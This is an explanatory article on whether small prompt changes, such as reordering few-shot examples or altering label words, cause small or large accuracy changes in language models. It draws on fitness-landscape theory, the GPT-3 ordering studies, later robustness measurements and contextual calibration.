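# Whether small changes to a prompt have small effects: example order, wording and the smooth-landscape assumption

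## What a smooth prompt landscape would be

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it starts from, such as an instruction or a question, sometimes with a few worked examples. The same task can be prompted in many ways. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a prompt can ask for the "sentiment" or the "tone", list the examples in one order or another, and put a colon or a dash before each answer. Prompt engineering is the work of choosing among such versions, by hand or with a program. Much of it is incremental refinement, which means changing a phrase, testing the result, and keeping the new version if it scores better.

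The method relies on the smooth-landscape assumption, which Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, describes as the belief that "small modifications to prompts yield proportionally small changes in performance". Some experiments seem to contradict it directly. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that reordering four examples could raise the accuracy of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, from 54% to 93%. Whether such a result refutes the assumption depends on what "smooth" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

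### A prompt and its parts

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their subject with a prompt of three lines:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The first two lines are solved examples. The last line is the review to classify, without its label. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the experimenter takes whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" is more probable as the model's answer. Nobody retrains the model for the task. A prompt with a few solved examples is called a few-shot prompt.

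An experimenter can separately vary the set of examples, the format and the permutation in such a prompt. The format is the template around the content, which here consists of the field names "Input:" and "Sentiment:", the spacing, the line breaks and the words used as labels. Replacing "Input:" with "Review:" changes only the format. The permutation is the order of the examples. Two examples have two permutations, four have 24, and eight have 40,320.

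To score a prompt, the experimenter runs it on many reviews whose correct labels are known and calculates the share that the model gets right. This share would vary slightly with a different batch of reviews, or on a second run if the model picks its words partly at random. Because of this sampling noise, the share only estimates the expected score, which is what the experimenter wants to know. The expected score is the average over all the items the task might supply. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write it as E[*R*(*p*, *x*)], where *R* is a reward between 0 and 1 that prompt *p* earns on item *x*.

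### Which prompts are near each other

A prompt landscape is the set of possible prompts for a task, each with its expected score, together with a rule for which prompts count as near each other. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), which deals with software settings, defines a landscape more generally as a triplet of a set of candidates, a neighbourhood structure, and a function that assigns each candidate a number. Without the neighbourhood structure, there is only a list of prompts with scores, and no way to define how steeply scores change between nearby prompts.

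There are several ways to measure how far apart two prompts are. One is to count edits, so that two prompts are neighbours if a single small change, such as a new separator, turns one into the other. When only the order of the examples varies, the natural small change is to swap two adjacent examples. A prompt with four examples then has three such neighbours, and the farthest ordering, the exact reverse, is six swaps away. Another way is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

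Different rules can give different distances between the same two prompts. Moving the last of four examples to the front takes three swaps of adjacent examples but only one cut-and-paste, and it might barely change the prompt's embedding. Weinberger (1990) made the same point about landscapes in general in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*. The string 000001 becomes 000010 in one move if the rule permits swapping adjacent digits, and in two if it permits only changing one digit at a time. So a description of a prompt landscape as smooth or rough is incomplete without the rule, because the same landscape could easily be smooth under changes in meaning and rough under changes in punctuation.

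### Who relies on smoothness

People who tinker with a prompt's wording seem to rely on the landscape being smooth. Hintze admits that the evidence about how people revise their prompts is anecdotal, and that nobody has systematically studied how much they change at each revision.

The record is better for programs, because their procedure is written down. The simplest procedure is hill climbing, which starts somewhere, tries some alternatives, moves to the best of them if it improves on the current position, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues build their prompt optimiser on this loop. In their benchmark experiments, each of ten rounds produces three candidate prompts, and the program replaces its current best only if a candidate scores strictly higher on the available test items. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) describes beam search, a related method that carries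 several prompts forward instead of one. Its experiments kept two prompts at each step and went only two steps deep, but still improved on the starting prompts.

Programs do not always take small steps, though. A language model that rewrites an instruction may replace half its sentences. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) studies the consecutive revisions that other automatic systems, including TextGrad and GEPA, make to a prompt, because two optimisers with similar average gains may be making quite different kinds of edit. Hill climbing requires only that the neighbourhood of a good prompt, at whatever step size the program uses, is a better place to look than elsewhere, which is a weaker condition than the assumption as Hintze words it.

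### Three claims under one word

Suppose five prompts stand in a row, each a neighbour of the ones beside it, and their expected scores are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If the same scores came in the order 70, 50, 90, 60, 80, the spread (the best score minus the worst) would still be 40 points, but neighbouring prompts would differ by 20 to 40 points instead of 10.

In the ordered row, every edit moves the score by 10 points, and a person who accepts each improvement reaches 90 from any starting point. In the shuffled row, the step from 50 to 90 is a cliff, a large change in score between two neighbours, though there is no agreed threshold for "large". The shuffled row also has three local optima, which are prompts that score higher than all their neighbours. These are the 70 at one end, the 90 in the middle and the 80 at the other end. Someone who starts at 70 and accepts only improvements stays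 there, because the only neighbour scores 50. The shuffled row is rugged, meaning that a prompt's score is a poor guide to its neighbours' scores. Reporting only the spread would not distinguish the two rows.

The spread does put a minimum on the size of the largest step. If no two prompts in a set are more than *D* small edits apart and their scores span *S* points, at least one edit must change the score by *S*/*D* points or more. Any order of four examples can be turned into any other with at most six swaps of neighboring examples, so the 39-point difference that Zhao and colleagues measured implies that some swap changes the score by at least 6.5 points. The largest change may be much bigger, but the spread alone guarantees only 6.5 points, which few people would call an abrupt change.

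"Smooth" can therefore mean any of the following:

1. No single small edit changes the score much.
2. Prompts near each other have correlated scores.
3. Small uphill steps lead to a good prompt.

These properties are distinct, even though the ordered row has all of them and the shuffled row has none. The table shows this with a few more invented rows that have some of the properties but not others. The correlation in the table is the Pearson coefficient between each score and the next.

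| Scores along the row | Spread | Largest step | Correlation of neighbours | Local optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 70, 50, 90, 60, 80 | 40 | 40 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 70, 68, 72, 69, 71 | 4 | 4 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 50, 51, 52, 53, 90, 91, 92, 93 | 43 | 37 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 50, 60, 70, 60, 50, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 10 | 0.76 | 2 |

The row that begins 70, 68 is the shuffled row shrunk tenfold around its average. It is just as rugged and has just as many local optima, but no edit changes the score much, and a climber who gets stuck loses at most two points. In the row with the jump from 53 to 90, one edit raises the score by 37 points, but neighbouring scores are strongly correlated and a climber reaches the top from anywhere. The last row has modest steps and well-correlated neighbours, but a climber who starts from any of the first five prompts ends at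 70 and cannot reach the 90 further along through improvements alone.

Published work often mixes these meanings. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which is about computing piano fingerings, describes ruggedness as how rapidly fitness changes under small perturbations, but measures it by the correlation between successive points on a random walk. The shrunken row shows that these quantities differ, since its steps are a tenth the size but its correlation is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call the surface of prompt scores "deceptively rugged" because formatting changes moved accuracy a long way, yet in the same paper they say that semantically similar instructions tend to perform alike. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns how far a format change can move a score and the second concerns correlation across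 meaning, a distinction the word "rugged" obscures. Hintze illustrates ruggedness with an invented case in which changing "analyze" to "examine" halves a model's success at finding errors. That would be a single cliff, which doesn't determine the overall correlation or how well a hill-climbing search would do.

A row also exaggerates the climber's difficulties in one respect, because each prompt in it has at most two neighbours. A real prompt has hundreds, and it is a local optimum only if it scores better than all of them.

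### Where the idea comes from

The terms "peaks" and "valleys" come from evolutionary biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew a diagram in which each point was a possible combination of genes, and lines connected combinations that differed by one gene. Pigliucci (2008) recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* that five genes with two versions each give 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Five yes-or-no choices about a prompt's format would give the same network. Wright then added a dimension for how fit each combination made the organism, and drew the result as a contour map. He wrote that in such a "rugged field" selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", though there may be higher peaks across the valleys. For Wright, the central problem of evolution was how a species could cross those valleys.

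The hills came from interaction between genes. Dietrich and Skipper (2012), in *A Shifting Terrain*, quote a 1931 letter in which Wright told the statistician Ronald Fisher that mutations that were harmful individually could be harmonious in combination. Fisher doubted that separate peaks would be common. He argued that as the number of dimensions grows, stable peaks become fewer, and the landscape is more likely to have one summit with ridges running up to it. The contour map could not settle this because it reduced thousands of dimensions to two. Pigliucci objects that the combinations cannot be laid out flat with each one beside all its one-step neighbours, so the drawn peaks and valleys have no clear meaning.

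Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, replaced the landscape picture with a model whose ruggedness they could set. They had antibodies in mind, but the model is easily adapted to prompts. A prompt can be treated as *N* two-way choices, such as colon or dash, capitals or lower case, and one label word or another. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the prompt's score is the average of these contributions. A choice's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* others, and the model draws a random number for every combination of those settings.

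When *K* is 0, each choice has a better setting regardless of the others. One edit changes the score by at most 1/*N*, and improving the choices one at a time leads to the only peak. When *K* is *N* − 1, its maximum, every edit redraws every contribution, so neighbouring scores are unrelated, and the expected number of local optima is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1). The number climbs quickly between these extremes. In simulations with 16 choices (65,536 possible combinations), Kauffman and Weinberger found on average 26 local optima at *K* = 2, 184 at *K* = 4, 1,109 at *K* = 8 and 4,370 at *K* = 15. In this model, raising *K* brings larger steps, weaker correlation and more local optima together, which may be one reason people speak of them as a single thing, but they need not occur together in prompts.

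A year later, Weinberger supplied the measurement, which is how strongly scores *s* steps apart are correlated on a long random walk. The walk starts at a random point and moves to a random neighbour at each step, whether or not that neighbour scores better. On many landscapes the correlation decays roughly exponentially with *s*, and the rate of decay gives a correlation length, the number of steps after which scores are only weakly correlated with the starting score. For NK landscapes with 96 sites, Weinberger measured lengths of 25 steps at *K* = 2, 11 at *K* = 8 and 1.4 at *K* = 48. The method assumes that the walk has the same statistics wherever it begins, which is a strong assumption for prompts, because a region of tidy paraphrases may be very different from a region of odd ones. Both Hintze and Zhu et al. have applied the method to prompts, using cosine distance in place of steps.

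The correlation between neighbours, *ρ*, measures how much of a good prompt's advantage survives a small edit on average. If scores across the landscape have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and follow a joint normal distribution, then a random neighbour of a prompt that scores *x* has an expected score of *μ* + *ρ*(*x* − *μ*), with a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). Suppose prompts for a task average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and someone has found one that scores 85. If *ρ* is 0.9, a random small edit yields 83.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so most of the advantage survives and improvements are easy to find. If *ρ* is 0.2, the same edit yields 73 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8, which is hardly better than a prompt drawn at random.

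## Reordering the same examples

The first large measurements of the effects of small prompt changes varied the order of the examples. Order is convenient to vary because every permutation contains the same words and the same information about the task. Zhao and colleagues remark that the order of training examples is usually an afterthought in ordinary machine learning.

### GPT-3 and the film reviews

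Their main experiment used a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. They drew ten random sets of four examples from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, kept the format fixed, and measured the model's accuracy on all 24 orderings of each set. The lowest and highest accuracies they quote for reordering, 54.3% and 93.4%, come from these 240 prompts. Half of the sentences in SST-2 are positive, so the worse order did little better than guessing, while the better one was close to the best results of the time. Reordering a set could affect accuracy as much as replacing it with a different set, and sometimes more.

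A smaller demonstration in the appendix bears more directly on the smooth-landscape assumption. The prompt has two examples, a negative one that calls a film "fairly lame" and a positive one that calls another "quiet, introspective and entertaining". The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly with the negative example first, but only 51.3% with the positive example first. Swapping two adjacent examples is the smallest possible change of order, and here it lowered accuracy by 37.2 points. This refutes the claim that no small edit changes the score much, at least for this model and task.

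This two-example case doesn't settle the other two claims, because two examples have only two orders, too few to measure a correlation between neighbours or test a search. Zhao and colleagues also picked the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cliffs are. The better-known 39-point range is weaker evidence of abrupt change, because it is a spread across orders and doesn't show how much neighbouring orders differ.

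Adding more examples did not reliably make accuracy more stable. Zhao and colleagues tested up to 16 examples on three tasks, and accuracy still varied widely. Each run used different examples in an arbitrary order, so the variation reflects both the choice of examples and their order. With the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), going from four examples to eight cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.9 points to 2.6 on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic. The same change raised it from 5.8 to 7.8 on DBPedia, which asks what kind of thing an encyclopaedia entry describes.

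This paper varies the prompt format as well as the examples and their order. Its 15 formats for SST-2 differ by much more than minor changes in wording, so summaries that describe the paper as a test of such changes are mostly wrong. One format is a bare template with "Review:" and "Answer:", another imitates an encyclopaedia page about a film's critical reception, and in a third a friend asks for a rating of 0 or 5 stars. The label names also change, from Positive and Negative to good and bad, Yes and No, or True and False. Some formats did better on average than others, and under every format accuracy still varied widely with the choice of examples. Going from the bare template to the mock encyclopaedia page is a large change by any count of edits, so the differences among the SST-2 formats again show the spread in accuracy across prompts rather than the effect of a small change. The closest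 thing to a wording test is a side experiment on recalling facts, which used 15 paraphrased templates for each of three relations, such as a person's place of birth.

### Six sizes of model

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) devoted *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* to example order. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and two sizes of GPT-3 on eleven text classification tasks, scoring each prompt on 256 items. Most tasks used four examples per prompt. For each task, they drew five sets of examples and ran each set in 24 orders, for a total of 120 runs. They used only two sets and 12 orders of each for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because of its cost.

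The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in percentage points. In the Subj task, the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective. The last column averages the means and the standard deviations over all eleven tasks.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | Subj | Eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 51.9 ± 5.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 54.4 ± 7.9 | 50.7 ± 7.6 |
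| GPT-2 | 0.8 billion | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 | 57.5 ± 9.0 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 61.8 ± 7.0 |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 62.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |

On SST-2, the deviation stayed above ten points for models with 0.3 to 2.7 billion parameters, then almost vanished in the largest model. On Subj, the largest model still had a deviation of 7.3 points, so increasing model size reduced the problem but did not remove it. The small deviations near the top of the table are not a sign of robustness, because a model that performs near chance has little accuracy to lose. The smallest GPT-2 scored 52.1% on Subj, where guessing gives 50%.

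These deviations cover different sets of examples as well as different orders. To isolate order, Lu and colleagues took one set of two positive and two negative reviews and tested all 24 orders. Accuracy exceeded 85% with some orders and was close to 50% with others. They also gave the GPT-2 models longer lists of examples and tried up to 24 orders of each. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but the variation between orders stayed high and in some cases grew.

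One of their side experiments comes close to measuring the effect of a single small change in format. They repeated SST-2 with four templates, two of which differ only in the label words. Changing "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" lowered the mean accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 54.5% and raised that of the 0.3-billion-parameter model from 61.0% to 68.3%. Another template kept the original labels but replaced the field names "Review" and "Sentiment" with "Input" and "Prediction". That raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 80.4% and lowered the 0.8-billion-parameter model from 74.5% to 66.6%.

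Each of these figures is an average over many prompts, so one lucky order cannot explain it. If the runs used the same examples and orders with both sets of labels, at least one prompt must have lost 12.3 points or more when only its label words changed. If we treat the pair of labels as a single choice, that is a large change between neighbouring prompts.

### The missing comparison between neighbours

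Neither of the 2021 papers reports whether neighbouring orders have similar scores, although both experiments produced the data needed to check. Each of the 24 orders has three neighbours, which gives 36 pairs to compare. Both papers instead plot the scores as a distribution, which does not show which orders are neighbours.

A hypothetical case shows what the spread and distribution of scores leave out. Suppose a prompt has two positive and two negative examples, and the model's accuracy is 90% when a positive example comes last and 50% otherwise. Twelve of the 24 orders then score 90% and twelve score 50%. There are 36 pairs of neighbouring orders, meaning orders that differ by one swap of adjacent examples. Twelve of these pairs differ in the last two examples, and in eight of those the swap changes the final label and shifts accuracy by 40 points. The other 28 swaps don't change accuracy.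 The correlation between neighbours' scores is 0.56. If the same 24 scores were assigned to the orders at random, the distribution and its 40-point spread would be the same, but the expected correlation would be close to zero.

In the first case, a person who tries a few swaps can discover the rule and apply it, but in the second they can learn only the scores of individual orders. Even in the first case, a program that accepts only improvements would stall at the four of the 24 orders that end in two negative examples, because moving a positive example to the end takes two swaps and the first doesn't improve the score.

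Lu and colleagues looked for a general rule about which orders work well. They grouped the orders by their pattern of labels (two positive and two negative examples give six patterns) and compared how the patterns ranked across models. The rankings were inconsistent, so no pattern was good for all the models. A rule could still hold for a single model.

### Good orders do not carry over

An order that worked well on one model did not always work well on another, either. One permutation gave 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by score for each model and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3.

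The 0.05 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest model's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, or one or two items out of 256. When 24 orders differ by so little, their ranking is largely due to chance and should not be expected to correlate with any other ranking. Chance is a less likely explanation for the order that fell from 88.7% to 51.6%, a difference of about 95 items, but that is a single, selected example.

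Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result in *Order Matters* with OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that take both images and text. Each prompt contained four captioned photographs of faces, and the task was to caption a fifth. The rank correlation over the 24 possible orders was −0.09 between two versions with three and four billion parameters. Unrelated rankings of 24 things typically give correlations within about 0.2 of zero, so this figure and the one for GPT-3 are both what one would expect if the models' rankings of the orders were unrelated.

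When an example order that works well for one model works poorly for another, the two models have different prompt landscapes, so someone who tunes the order and then upgrades the model may have to start again. This is little evidence about smoothness, because two models could each have a perfectly smooth landscape with the peak in a different place.

### Choosing the examples or ordering them

Much of the later research focused on which examples to include, assuming that their order mattered less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. For each model and task, they drew ten sets of examples and applied ten permutations to each set, giving a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies, each measured on 500 test items. They measured sensitivity to order by the standard deviation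 along a row (one set, ten orders) and sensitivity to the choice of examples by the standard deviation down a column (one order, ten sets).

Applying the same order to different sets of examples requires a common starting arrangement, so Li and colleagues sorted every set alphabetically, by label first in the classification tasks. They then defined each permutation as a rearrangement of the sorted list.

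The average deviation in accuracy was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 points for selection, so shuffling the examples changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing them. Selection mattered 46% more than order on tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics problems, but only 9% more in classification.

Both averages are small compared with the 2021 deviations. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.97 points, the best of ten orders will beat the worst by about 6 points on average. A score based on 500 items has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of that gap is sampling noise, though part of the noise cancels because every order was tested on the same items. The comparison with 2021 is rough, because Li and colleagues used prompts with 8 to 28 examples, and the classification tasks had balanced labels and often more than two classes.

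A few combinations of model and task were far more sensitive to order than average. The deviation across orders was 8.8 points for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on DBPedia, 6.1 points for GPT-5-nano on the same task, and 5.3 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Larger models within a family were usually less sensitive, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive than 11 of the 14 open models.

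The same authors then searched for good orders by brute force. They drew 128 random permutations, kept the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 items outside the test set, and then ran it on the test set. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on DBPedia, the average order scored 32.6%, the chosen order scored 63.7%, and the order that did best on the test set scored 64.3%. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic problems, the same model averaged 65.8%, the chosen order scored 66.9%, and the best order scored 69.6%.

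Li and colleagues say the method recovers more than 95% of the best possible accuracy on tasks with written answers. On GSM8K, however, an average order already reaches 94.5% of the best accuracy. The method achieved 29% of the possible improvement over an average order, which is a more informative measure.

Random sampling of this kind does not depend on the smooth-landscape assumption, since it works equally well when neighbouring orders are unrelated. But 128 draws cover only a tiny part of the possible orders of eight or more examples, so researchers still look for better ways to search. *PLR* (2026), for instance, applies the Plackett–Luce model, a probability distribution over rankings, to the ordering of examples.

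Li and colleagues also applied the best permutation for GSM8K to MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best one for MATH to GSM8K. In both directions, the transferred order did no better than an average one. This is hardly surprising, because they defined a permutation by the examples' alphabetical positions. A permutation might put the third example in alphabetical order first, but the third example in one dataset has no particular connection with the third in the other.

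### Models of 2026

Reordering the examples in a prompt can still have a large effect on accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that changed only the order of five examples, keeping the model and 1,000 MMLU questions fixed. Across five orders, accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The lowest score came from the order in which the examples appeared in their source, so someone who simply copied them would not have known that another order could score 34 points higher.

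The paper cautions that testing five orders on one model is not enough to estimate an average effect. Those five are also a small fraction of the 120 possible orders, so the true spread may be wider. In another of the paper's experiments, changing the method of extracting answers shifted one model's accuracy by 56 points, so order may have affected accuracy here partly by changing how well answers could be extracted.

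The leading models of spring 2026 look steadier, at least on mathematics. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, shuffled solved examples in prompts for two Gemini models. They counted an item as flipped if any two of the orders they tried gave different answers. At most 0.5% of 200 GSM8K items flipped, compared with between 32% and 54% of items on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their explanation is that an arithmetic problem has one right answer, while many programs can solve the same programming problem, and the order of the examples may influence which one the model writes. If so, many of the HumanEval flips are changes from one acceptable program to another and would not affect the score.

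The paper's main results leave out this test, partly because people now use few-shot prompts less often. Most of the paper concerns the order of other material, such as answer options, passages of evidence, documents and images. It tested 18 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with six orders per item. On average across five kinds of material, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 13% of items, Claude Opus 4.7 on 17%, ChatGPT 5.5 on 19% and the smallest open model on 62%. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate.

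Some of this instability occurs even when the order stays the same. When Paruchuri and colleagues sent Gemini 3.1 Pro the same medical images six times in the same order, 3% of its answers flipped, compared with 10% when the order changed. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 10% and 14%.

The share of answers that change under a new order does not directly show how much accuracy varies between orders, because an answer can change from one wrong option to another, and a correct answer lost can offset one gained. In tests with the Gemini models, a single order gave an average accuracy of 62.9%. Choosing the best of the six orders with hindsight gave 67.4%, and choosing the worst gave 58.0%. That 9.4-point range is the most that choosing among the six orders could change accuracy, and it is modest compared with the share of answers that changed.

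Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that moving the whole block of examples within the prompt can also change many answers without a matching change in accuracy. Across ten open models, putting the block at the start gave the most accurate results, with gains of up to 6 points. Putting it at the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of the answers to question-answering tasks without making them more accurate.

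The widest recent gaps come from reordering many items that the model must process together in one prompt, none of them a solved example. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested set patterns of items with different labels, for instance with the majority label at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy differed between the best and worst patterns by at least 40 points for every model, and by around 90 points for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. It was generally highest with the majority first and often fell below chance with the majority in the middle.

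Some of those figures come from few usable runs. The patterns also differ by many swaps, so small changes from each swap could add up to even a 90-point gap. Performance followed the position of the majority label fairly consistently, which seems closer to a broad slope than to scattered scores.

Other work finds little effect. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured loss, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers, in text classification experiments. The standard deviation across random orders was about 11% of the mean loss. The paper therefore ignores order and models only which examples the prompt contained. However, a small change in loss can accompany a large change in accuracy, because a small shift in probability can change many answers when the model gives the leading options nearly equal probabilities.

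### Long lists of examples

Recent models can read prompts with hundreds of examples, which seems to make order matter less for classification. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples did not change the average margin (the right answer's lead over its rivals) in small open models. Examples near the end still had more influence on the parts of the network that read them, but other parts offset this.

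Reasoning tasks may behave differently. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used examples that spell out the steps of a solution, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders. They reproduced others' finding that order has little effect on classification when there are many examples, but they report that accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more across orders as they added examples.

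Their follow-up on a new set of examples only partly supports this trend. On geometry problems, the standard deviation for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose steadily from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90. On number theory, the deviation for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was much less stable on geometry, with a deviation of 3.6 points at 16 examples, 8.1 at 32 and 6.3 at 90. A standard deviation estimated from five orders has an error of roughly a third of its value, so differences like that between 0.8 and 0.9 are well within the error.

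Chung and colleagues tested a property that might distinguish good orders from bad ones. They turned each example into an embedding, treated an order as a path through the resulting points, and measured how sharply the path turned at each example. With the same 16 geometry examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when the path had gentle turns and 72.7% when it had sharp ones. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so in this case the effect of order shrank as the list grew.

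Across random orders of 128 mathematics examples, the correlation between sharpness and accuracy was −0.55, so sharpness accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy. Swapping two adjacent examples in the middle of a list alters only four of the path's 126 turns, so two neighbouring orders must have nearly the same average sharpness. To the extent that accuracy depends on average sharpness, they should also have similar accuracy, though this inference is not in the paper. But the correlation comes from a small number of random orders, and it leaves 70% of the variation unexplained, any part of which could change abruptly with a single swap.

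## Why a small change can move the score so far

Swapping the two film reviews lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 37 points, but it may not have made the model any worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Zhao and colleagues trace most of the instability they measured to a bias toward one answer, which changes with the prompt. Even a modest bias can sharply lower accuracy, because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong.

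### Three biases

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that is most frequent among the examples. On SST-2, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled far more than half of the test sentences positive when most of its examples were positive. The bias also affects free-text answers. On LAMA, which tests factual recall by having the model complete sentences such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four in its prompt, though only 24.7% should have. Zhao and colleagues also attribute to this bias the finding that one example can be worse than none. Mean accuracy on DBPedia fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's class.

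Recency bias is a model's tendency to give answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. On LAMA, the model repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to give answers that were common words in its training text. DBPedia has 14 classes of equal size, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

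### How a steady shift becomes a cliff

Suppose a model classifies equal numbers of negative and positive reviews. The probability it gives to "Positive" is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5 for the negative reviews, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the positive ones. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, every answer is right. Now suppose reordering the examples in the prompt raises every probability by 0.1. The negative reviews now lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so half of them cross the cut-off and accuracy falls to 75%. If the probabilities rise by 0.2, all the negative reviews cross and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Yet every positive review still ranks above every negative one, and moving the cut-off to 0.7 would bring accuracy back to 100%.

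Accuracy in this example falls by 2.5 points for each rise of 0.01, which is steep but continuous. The drop becomes abrupt because edits to a prompt are discrete, so two examples can't be partly swapped.

The steepness depends on how many reviews lie close to the cut-off. If half the reviews are negative, a small rise of *δ* changes accuracy by about (*f*_P − *f*_N)*δ*/2, where *f*_P and *f*_N are the densities of positive and negative reviews just below the cut-off. In the example, *f*_N is 5 and *f*_P is 0, which gives the 2.5-point drop. A model that gave every negative review 0.02 and every positive review 0.98 would lose no accuracy from a rise of 0.2. This may be why example order hardly affected the largest GPT-3 on SST-2.

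With one of the prompts that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-3 behaved much like the invented model. The prompt biased GPT-3 toward "Positive", so with a cut-off of 0.5 it often classified negative reviews as positive. With a cut-off of 0.68, it classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

Researchers often measure a lean in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. Adding one unit, called a nat, multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. Moving a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 is a shift of 0.75 nats, and a review at 0.3 needs 0.85 nats to reach 0.5. Shifts of this size are common. In the small open models studied in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reordering twelve examples moved the right answer's lead by more than a nat on half of the prompts, though the average lead stayed the same. The average matters because shifts hurt the score most when they push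 every item toward the same label, while shifts in different directions partly cancel out.

With the two-review prompt, the model did well when the positive review came last but little better than guessing when the negative review came last. Recency bias alone does not explain this gap, because if it were equally strong in both orders, each should lose about the same amount of accuracy. The gap makes sense if the model was also biased toward answering "Negative" in general, since a positive review at the end would offset that bias and a negative one would reinforce it. This is a conjecture, as Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the model gave each answer with those two prompts.

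### Contextual calibration

If the problem is a bias toward one answer, an experimenter who can measure the bias can also correct for it. Zhao and colleagues measure it by replacing the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and keeping the rest of the prompt. An unbiased model should assign "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability for this input. After the examples about subpar acting and a beautiful film, GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

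Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. Suppose a review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. With more labels, the corrected scores are **Wp**, where **p** is the list of label probabilities and **W** is a diagonal matrix containing the reciprocals of the content-free probabilities. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt, but the content-free probabilities must be measured again for every prompt because they depend on the examples, their order and the format.

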